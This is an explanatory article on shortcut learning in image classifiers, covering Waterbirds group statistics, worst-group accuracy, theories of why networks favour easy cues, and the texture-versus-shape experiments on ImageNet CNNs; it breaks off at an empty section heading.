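# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: multiple biases, worst-group accuracy and the measurement of bias amplification

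## Shortcuts, groups and the ways of scoring a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers give the network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the output mostly matches the labels. Shortcut learning occurs when the network achieves this match by relying on something that merely accompanies the object in those pictures, such as the scenery behind it. The classifier then does well on similar pictures but badly when the scenery changes. Researchers have found this in photographs of animals, chest X-rays and pictures of faces. Ordinary test scores tend not to reveal it, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures.

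### A dataset of birds

The usual small example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, puffins and mallards count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land.

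A network could use many visual properties, or cues, to classify these images, such as the shape of the bill, the webbing of the feet, the texture of waves or the green of the bamboo. The bird's body is the core feature, meaning a cue that belongs to the intended task. A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but is not part of the task, such as the one between background and label, which agree in 95% of the training images. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the association changes. A classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever the picture contains a lake is using a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes the spurious correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions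 on that correlation.

A spurious correlation can also hold outside the dataset, since real waterbirds do spend more of their time on water. The background is spurious because the task is to classify the bird. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the lake would be the relevant cue and the bird would be a distraction. Other spurious correlations come only from how people collected the pictures, such as when only the photographer of the waterbirds signs the prints.

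Background type is the bias attribute in Waterbirds, an annotated property that is spuriously correlated with the label. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups, a group being all the images that share one combination of label and bias attribute. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list their sizes in the training set:

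| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 4,555 images whose background matches the bird are bias-aligned, and the other 240 are bias-conflicting. The bias ratio, written q, is the share of a class's training images that contain the cue associated with that class. Here q is 0.95 for both classes.

### What training minimises

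A network of this kind works in layers. The early ones turn pixels into simple measurements, later ones combine these into features (numbers that might track feathers, or foliage), and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up a score for every label. The scores become probabilities. For each training image the loss is −log p, where p is the probability on the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Standard training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), nudges all the weights in whatever direction lowers the average loss over the n training images. That average is also a sum over groups, each weighted by its size:

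$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image i, and $n_g$ and $L_g$ are the size and average loss of group g.

The 56 waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795 in the average loss, a little over 1%. If a half-trained network gives the right label a probability of only 0.1 for each of them, each has a high loss of 2.3, but together they add only 0.027 to the average. Reducing the loss on each landbird on land by 0.037 would lower the average by the same amount. The average loss can therefore be low even when the network misclassifies almost every image in one group.

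This arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because a big enough network can fit every training image, including the 56. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a standard fifty-layer image network, already trained on other photographs) for 300 passes over Waterbirds, after which it classified every training image in all four groups correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. It had fitted the rare pictures without learning much that carried over to others like them. When they stopped after a single pass, average accuracy was only slightly lower, at 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

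### Four accuracies from one table

Four common measures of accuracy differ only in how they weight the groups. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers when the test images have the same mix of groups as the training images. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the bias attribute no longer predicts the label. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, build such a set with equally many images for every combination of label and attribute, so accuracy on it is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. Bias-conflicting accuracy is accuracy on the same set without the bias-aligned images. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group.

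Take an invented classifier for dogs and cats, in a world where dogs mostly appear outdoors and cats mostly indoors, and test it on 1,000 images with the same mix as its training data:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs outdoors (bias-aligned) | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Dogs indoors (bias-conflicting) | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Cats indoors (bias-aligned) | 350 | 343 | 98% |
| Cats outdoors (bias-conflicting) | 20 | 8 | 40% |

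- Average accuracy: (594 + 21 + 343 + 8) / 1,000 = 96.6%
- Unbiased accuracy: (99 + 70 + 98 + 40) / 4 = 76.75%
- Bias-conflicting accuracy: (70 + 40) / 2 = 55%
- Worst-group accuracy: 40%

If a better model classified 18 of the 20 outdoor cats correctly instead of 8, average accuracy would rise by only one percentage point, to 97.6%. Worst-group accuracy would rise to 70%, which is the accuracy on indoor dogs, the new worst group.

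Worst-group accuracy is often measured on very few pictures, which makes it imprecise. With 20 outdoor cats, each one changes the score by five percentage points, and the standard error is about eleven. Sagawa and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting each class evenly between land and water in their validation and test images. They could do this because they were making the pictures themselves, an option most people don't have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods using validation data as skewed as the training data, and found that it contained too few minority images to choose between models reliably. A high worst-group score is also not sufficient. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models on twelve datasets and found that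 worst-group accuracy trades off against other things a user may want, such as worst-case precision (precision is the share of images given a label for which that label is correct).

Papers also calculate average accuracy on Waterbirds differently. Because the test set is balanced across backgrounds, Sagawa and colleagues reweight their group accuracies to the training shares before averaging them. Roder and Schweighofer report plain accuracy on the test images, which for an ERM-trained ResNet-50 is 93.6%, with 74.9% in the worst group. Background predicts nothing in the test set, so the 93.6% is an unbiased accuracy and isn't comparable with the reweighted 97.3%. Two unbiased accuracies can also differ if they weight the classes differently. If the invented test set kept its 630 dogs and 370 cats but split each evenly between indoors and outdoors, the same classifier would score 78.8% rather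 than 76.75%, because it is better on dogs and there are more of them.

Waterbirds is still in use, partly because it is still not trivial for newer models. Vision-language models learn from captioned images and can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, without training on the dataset. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested two of them this way. CLIP's accuracy was 74.5% on average and 51.3% in the worst group, and SigLIP 2's was 72.4% and 50.9%. Roder and Schweighofer explicitly told a larger model, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, to ignore the background, and it still reached only 70.6% in its worst group, against 86.5% overall. A low worst-group score does not by itself prove that the background caused the errors, because some of these models are not very good at the task in general. But Zaazou and Thomas also found that SigLIP 2's internal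 representation of a pasted scene is close to the sum of its representations of the object alone and the background alone (a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 would be an exact match in direction), so the representation contains background information that the model could use to classify the image.

### Three things people call bias

Researchers use "bias" for a skew in a dataset, a model's reliance on a cue, and a gap in performance between groups of people. The three often occur together, which is probably why they share a name, but each can occur without the others.

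A model trained on a skewed dataset does not always rely on the skew. Nam and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50.34% on unbiased test images, compared with 96.41% for one trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour instead, with the digit as the bias attribute, the association was just as strong, but the network scored 99.97%, compared with 100.0% after training on unbiased data. They call this second kind of bias benign, and argue that a skewed cue reduces accuracy only when it is easier to learn than the intended one.

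Reliance can also exist where the dataset at hand has no skew. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on pictures that contained no people. The finished network was still highly sensitive to people in the image. The skew was in the first dataset, so an auditor who inspected only the data for the final task would not find it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct an inherited bias. How much of the network is retrained also seems to matter. When Salman and colleagues planted an artificial cue in the first dataset and spread it evenly over the classes in the second,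 the reliance disappeared if they retrained every layer but persisted if they retrained only the last.

A classifier can rely heavily on a cue and still be equally accurate for different groups of people. For example, an age classifier might lean towards "old" for men and "young" for women, so that it is right for 90% of old men and young women but 60% of young men and old women. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 75% for both men and women, so comparing accuracy by sex would not reveal its reliance on sex.

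The best evidence for a gap without the other two comes from Bell and Sagun (2022), *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*. They took FairFace, a collection of face photographs annotated with perceived race and age, and cut it down so that every race annotation had the same number of images and the same spread of ages. They then trained a network from scratch to estimate age. It did worst on the faces annotated as black. In all but one comparison, the gap was also wider than when they trained a separate network on each group, which suggests that joint training favoured the groups that were easier to learn. Other associations, such as with lighting, may remain after matching on race and age, and the experiment cannot fully rule them out as a cause. It does show that balancing the annotated groups is not enough to remove the gap.

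Gaps between groups can have several other causes, which call for different remedies. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, describe medical datasets in which one group is scanned at a later stage of disease, has the disease more often, or gets less accurate labels. Even a model that made no errors on such a dataset would reproduce the problem. Bias amplification is a separate concept, meaning that an attribute and a label are more strongly associated in a model's predictions than in its training data.

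### Where the terms come from

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the phrase "shortcut learning" its present meaning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They group decision rules by the images on which they work. Some rules work only on the training images. Others also work on new images drawn in the same way (an i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed, test). Fewer still also work on images that differ systematically from the training set (an out-of-distribution test). A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the out-of-distribution test, while the intended rule passes both.

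In their toy example, a small network learns to separate stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network could solve the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No i.i.d. test can distinguish these rules. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location.

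Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that the problem was older than their name for it. Earlier work had called it dataset bias, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. Other communities study overlapping questions. Group robustness researchers, including Sagawa and colleagues, study how to make a model perform well in every group. Delzer and Bender complain that these communities still mostly cite their own work.

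Researchers do not fully agree on definitions either. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that this excludes perfect correlations, and they seem to be right, since a background that matched the bird in every training image would predict the label perfectly without being part of the task. When Roder and Schweighofer created this situation by removing the 240 bias-conflicting images from Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

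Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to rely on the simplest cue when several predict the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) gave networks several features that each predicted the label perfectly, and the networks relied only on the simplest one.

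## Why training settles on the easier cue

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to train by hand, and it reproduces much of what goes wrong in larger ones. Each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two measurements, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature equals y in every image. The shortcut equals 5y in 95% of the images and −5y in the other 5%. The factor of 5 represents a cue that takes up more of the picture, as a lake does compared with a duck. A good rule would ignore the shortcut, because the core feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

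### One step of training

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier that ERM can train. It is like a network's last layer on its own, and its score is a weighted sum of the two measurements. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin, m, is the score times y, so it is positive when the answer is right. The loss on an image is log(1 + e^−m), the same −log p as before. At each step the image pulls the weights towards the right answer with strength 1/(1 + e^m), which is close to zero when the margin is already large.

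Both weights start at zero, so every image pulls with strength 1/2. The average pulls are:

$$\text{core: } \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{shortcut: } \tfrac12\,(0.95\times 5 - 0.05\times 5) = 2.25$$

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.05 and 0.225. The margin is then 0.05 + 5 × 0.225 = 1.175 on a bias-aligned image and 0.05 − 5 × 0.225 = −1.075 on a bias-conflicting one. The classifier gets every conflicting image wrong, even though one of its features predicts the label perfectly. This happens mainly because the shortcut feature has a larger magnitude. If it were ±1 instead of ±5, the weights would be 0.05 and 0.045, and the classifier would get every image right after the first step.

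More training corrects the error, but slowly. Each conflicting image produces a large gradient because the model misclassifies it, but these images make up only 5% of the data. At this step size, the model classifies them correctly after about 230 steps, when the weights are near 1.8 and 0.36.

### Training without end

When some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

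Suppose first that the training set contains no conflicting images. The only condition is that core weight + 5 × shortcut weight ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are 1/26 for the core feature and 5/26 for the shortcut. The shortcut then supplies 25/26 of the score, so the classifier misclassifies any image where the shortcut indicates the wrong class.

A single conflicting image introduces a second condition, core weight − 5 × shortcut weight ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions shows that the core weight must be at least 1, and the smallest solution is (1, 0). The solution is the same whether one image in a million conflicts or 5% do, because the maximum-margin solution depends on which kinds of image are present, not on how many there are.

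Gradient descent converges slowly. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the rate as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. In the example with 5% conflicting images, the shortcut's weight settles near 0.29 while the core weight grows with the logarithm of t, so the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core weight approaches zero.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the same two-feature setup to show that shortcut learning is harder to explain than it looks. A maximum-margin classifier trained on these data ignores the shortcut, but classifiers trained on real images still use it, even when the core feature is also perfectly predictive. The paper traces the difference to two kinds of skew. Statistical skew is the imbalance described above, which slows training. Geometric skew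 arises when the classifier can easily find some other way to fit the few images that conflict with the shortcut.

### Memorising the exceptions

The other means is detail. A real image contains thousands of measurements besides the two cues, and some combination of them is peculiar to that image. Suppose each conflicting image has a private pattern of strength 10 that appears nowhere else. The classifier can now keep using the shortcut and put a small weight on each private pattern to cancel the resulting error. For k conflicting images, the maximum-margin weights work out as

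$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+k}{26+k}, \qquad w_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{5}{26+k}$$

and each private pattern gets the same weight as the shortcut.

| Conflicting training images | Core's part of the score | Shortcut's part | New conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | wrong |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | right |

The classifier gets every training image right in all four rows. A new conflicting image has a new private pattern, for which the classifier has no weight, so the shortcut determines the prediction. The same effect now takes 25 conflicting images instead of one. If the private patterns had a strength of 1 instead of 10, a single conflicting image would already give the core feature 0.80 of the score.

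Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images. The core feature predicted the label perfectly, the shortcut was ten times as large and matched the label in 90% of images, and the other 298 inputs were random noise. The classifier got every training image right, but on new images it scored about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. They also proved that the shortcut outweighs the core feature in the maximum-margin solution whenever the conflicting images are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. The classifier had fewer weights than training images, so this kind of memorisation does not require an enormous model.

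Larger models can still make it worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on a reweighted loss, which gives every group the same total weight. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which very few of the blond people are men. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, where they trained a simple classifier on the outputs of a fixed network, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among large ones.

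Their explanation is that memorising an image requires larger weights, and training favours small ones. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the images that conflict with it, while a model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise every image in which that feature is unclear, which may be many more. In their simulations, larger models had lower worst-group accuracy only when the conflicting images were rare and the core feature was much noisier than the shortcut. Puli and colleagues' core feature had no noise, so their result must come from the shortcut's large magnitude. The two explanations are compatible, but they predict poor worst-group accuracy in different datasets.

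A further experiment supports the memorisation account. Deleting images changes the maximum-margin solution, whereas reweighting them does not. Sagawa and colleagues discarded CelebA images until all groups were the same size. This left only 3.4% of the data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of just 15.1%. The effect of model size is specific to the reweighted loss, since under plain ERM the worst group did badly at every size.

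### Simple cues

In the two-feature example, "easier" means larger. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* instead defines a cue as easier if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify by that cue alone. A linear cue needs one piece, with one class on each side, while a "5-slab" cue needs four because the classes alternate across five bands.

To find out which cues a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of one cue among the images, so that it no longer matched the label. In one experiment, a network had one linear cue and 249 banded ones, all perfectly predictive. Shuffling all 249 banded cues made no difference to how well the network ranked the images, but shuffling the linear cue reduced its ranking to chance. The result was the same for pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks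 used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% on the photographs alone.

The preference can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. When the linear cue was right for 95% of images and the banded cues were right for 100%, the networks still used the linear cue and scored about 95%. Without the linear cue, the same networks learned the banded ones and scored 100%.

These results come from data that the researchers designed to have a clear ranking of cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, the only networks that Shah and colleagues' theorem covers. For ordinary photographs, it is not obvious how many straight pieces a decision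 boundary must have to recognise a lake, or whether it must have more to recognise a duck.

Shah and colleagues' results also conflict with the maximum-margin explanation of Puli and colleagues, who argue that networks learn shortcuts because training favors a large margin. In Shah and colleagues' data, a classifier that used all the cues would have a much larger margin than one that used only the simplest, but the networks failed to find it. The two groups may mean different margins, since a network can have a large margin in its internal features and a small one in pixels.

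### Starved gradients

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) makes that last point about margins, but it is mainly about how a strong cue slows the learning of a weaker one. Once the shortcut gives most images a large margin, those images contribute little gradient to any weight, including the weight on the core feature. In the two-feature example, the core weight reaches 1.8 after about 70 steps without the shortcut and after about 230 with it.

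The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues define it more generally as occurring when strengthening one feature reduces the trained network's response to another. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks.

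They then tested spectral decoupling, a remedy that penalises large output scores instead of large weights to keep the model from becoming too confident on any image. On CelebA hair colour, ERM's accuracy was 94.6% on average and 40.4% in the worst group. With the penalty, the average fell to 91.6% and the worst group rose to 83.2%. This version of the penalty had four settings, so the improvement required extra tuning.

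Their experiment with coloured digits is more informative about the mechanism. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. ERM scored 23.7% on the test set and the penalised network 68.4%. On test images that contained colour and no digit, both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The penalised network had also learned the shapes, and colour produced less confident predictions in it, so shape could override colour. A weakness of this dataset is that a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong. Shape therefore predicts the label in at most 75% of images, less often than colour does in training, so there is a good statistical reason for any method that minimises average loss to use colour.

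### How available a cue is

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue. They varied availability by making the cue larger or by hiding it under nonlinear transformations. They also calculated how much a statistically ideal classifier would use each cue, and counted only a network's use beyond that amount as shortcut bias.

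In one set of experiments, the core cue was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the ideal classifier did, and deeper networks relied on it more than shallower ones. Similarly, when the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, a ResNet-18 favoured the shape that covered more of the picture, even when its colour was less predictive.

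The researchers also varied how well the background predicted the type of bird in Waterbirds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the two conflicted fell much further than it would have for the ideal classifier. Accuracy rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour. Because they changed the images directly, this is better evidence than a correlation between large backgrounds and errors.

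Their linear classifiers were almost unaffected by a cue's size, and they proved that a linear network has no availability bias, which seems to contradict the two-feature example. The results differ because their two classes overlap. The logistic loss therefore has a single minimum, and making a cue five times larger makes its final weight five times smaller. When the classes are separable, the loss has no minimum, and the solution depends on which weights are smallest. The proof also uses an approximation in which a linear network has only one direction to learn. Rescaling a cue cannot change that direction, so their measure of sensitivity is always zero. Linear classifiers can therefore have the bias, but only when the classes are separable or training stops early.

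Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, express the same idea as a matter of speed. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a very wide network learns. Under squared-error loss, training splits into independent directions, and the error along direction i shrinks as

$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where η is the step size and λᵢ, the eigenvalue, measures how strongly the data vary along that direction. For the two-feature example the eigenvalues are 25.8 and 0.18. The direction with the larger one consists almost entirely of the shortcut, and the classifier learns it about 140 times as fast. With several shortcuts, each may have its own speed.

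Lim and colleagues disagree with Puli and colleagues about the cause of shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues proposed losses that push all margins towards the same value, and proved that a linear classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature. Lim and colleagues proved that the shortcut can dominate even under a strong penalty on margins. Each proof holds under different assumptions. Puli and colleagues assume that the core feature is exactly +1 or −1, while Lim and colleagues assume that the images within each group vary. Photographs also vary, so equalising margins probably won't fully prevent a classifier from relying on the shortcut.

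Lim and colleagues' evidence from photographs is weaker than their theory. A ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA learned "shortcut labels" more readily than the true labels, but the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

### When a network gives up a shortcut

Whether a network eventually abandons a shortcut may depend on how much data it has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. A model's total description length is the length of its rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels. A simple shortcut gives a short rule that needs many corrections, while a complex core feature gives a long rule that needs few.

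Suppose describing the core rule takes 1,000 bits more than describing the shortcut. If the shortcut is right for 95% of images, correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the core rule gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 images. If the shortcut is right for 99%, the switch comes at about 12,400. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed features in the same order as an ideal compressor. The theory concerns the amount of data and does not imply that training longer on the same images would help. Longer training might hurt, since *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) raises the hypothesis that training to a very small loss strengthens simplicity bias.

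Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that longer training can remove a shortcut if weight decay is present. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If the shortcut solution has large weights and the solution based on real features has small ones, steady shrinking should eventually move the network from one to the other. The predicted delay is proportional to

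$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{structured}}}$$

where λ is now the strength of the decay and each V is a solution's sum of squared weights. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a tenfold difference in V, that is on the order of 23,000 steps. Very weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, and very strong decay should prevent the network from learning anything.

The assumption about weights is doubtful. In the two-feature example without conflicting images, the squared weights sum to 1/26 for the shortcut solution and 1 for the core solution, so weight decay would favour the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues' explanation of memorisation also requires the shortcut solution to be smaller. Truong and Truong contradict themselves, because their definition makes the shortcut solution larger but their argument for why networks reach it first makes it smaller.

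The test results are also mixed. Truong and Truong put coloured borders around small photographs in ten classes, with a different colour for each class, and measured accuracy on pictures without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the border matched the class in 50% of training images, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2%, which is chance, at 100%. Any theory of shortcuts would predict that decline. When they varied the weight decay instead, the delay did not follow the formula. In their main network, the weakest settings gave the best accuracy, 58–69%, compared with 55–58% at the intermediate settings where the shortcut was supposed to disappear.

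A ResNet-18 showed the predicted peak, with accuracy of 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% at weak, intermediate and strong decay. But when Truong and Truong replaced its batch normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal signals, with another kind of normalisation, the weights shrank just as much and accuracy was only 50.5%. Shrinking weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network has dropped its shortcut. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% at every strength of decay. Truong and Truong attribute this to the background affecting every layer, which leaves no separate set of large weights for the decay to remove.

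## Texture against shape: what the experiments show

Surface texture is probably an easy cue for a network to use. It repeats across an object, so a network can detect it in a small patch of the image, whereas detecting an outline requires information from distant parts. Experiments on whether networks classify by texture have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

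Most of the experiments test convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose layers slide small filters across the image. The training set is usually ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture came from different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only photographs that four standard networks all classified correctly. They then combined pairs by style transfer, which adjusts an image until it has the contours of one picture and the surface statistics of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. Excluding pairs from the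 same category left 1,200 images.

People saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them to choose the category they saw and did not mention shape or texture. The networks classified the same images. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}$$

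People had a shape share of 95.9% and ResNet-50 had 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

To change this preference, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The contours mostly survive, but the texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%. A network that could only use windows of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but for only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylised version, which suggests that the stylisation worked as intended.

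Training on stylised images alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one gave an accuracy of 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised images was more robust to almost every distortion the researchers tried, except blur. However, stylised training can increase a network's reliance on watermarks, so it is not a general cure for shortcuts.

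### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, investigated which part of training makes CNNs prefer texture. They first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn, using pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the architecture does not prevent a CNN from learning shape.

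Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, had a much larger effect. The standard recipe crops a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it. Such a piece often contains the object's texture but not its outline. When the researchers always cropped from the centre, ResNet-50's shape share rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series, they kept random crops but made them larger, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. The shape share reached 62.2% without any stylised images. Replacing the convolutions with self-attention, which lets each position weigh information from its neighbours, hardly changed the shape share (20.2%, against 23.2% for the matching CNN).

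The network also contains more information about shape than its answers reflect. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. It correctly identified the shape in 66.2% of the conflict images and the texture in 80.9%. The network's final layers gave this shape information little influence on the answer.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) adds evidence that the training images matter. Its training curriculum imitates how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from infancy. The resulting models relied on shape more strongly than any previously reported.

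### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the original experiment:

- The textures contain more than texture. They also carry colour and small shapes, such as recognisable parts of a chair.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture's category occupies more of the image than the shape's.
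- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the claim that the textures are impure. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that networks' accuracy on the textures correlated with their accuracy on pure shape images, which suggests that the textures contain some shape information. They also asked 88 people to identify the cues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some people may therefore have answered by shape because they could not tell what the texture was.

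The networks' preference for texture also depends on the image background. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually whitened the backgrounds of the conflict images and tested whether a network's internal representation of an image was closer to one with the same shape or one with the same texture. ResNet-50's representation was closer to the shape match in about 2% of trials with the full background and slightly over half with a white one. An untrained ResNet-50 also favoured shape, so overlapping pixels may explain part of this result. But the trained networks still favoured the shape match more often than chance when the researchers moved the objects. Geirhos and colleagues had also filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, and found a weaker texture preference.

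The objection to the icons is less convincing. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category, people still showed a substantial preference for shape. The icons on the response screen could still have influenced people, but they are unlikely to account for most of the 95.9%.

The shape share counts only answers that match an image's shape or texture, so it can hide how rarely a model recognises either. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One correctly identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while the other does so in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape share of 80%, although the first identifies neither in 90% of images. In Hermann and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 identified the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%, so the score excluded about 40% of its answers.

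Kim and colleagues made a new set of images that presents each cue in pure form, using some classes with a distinctive shape and others with a distinctive texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this set, compared with 0.77 on the old one. The new figure is not quite a correction of the old one, because the new set measures how well a network recognises each cue, not which cue it follows when they disagree.

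### Removing one cue at a time

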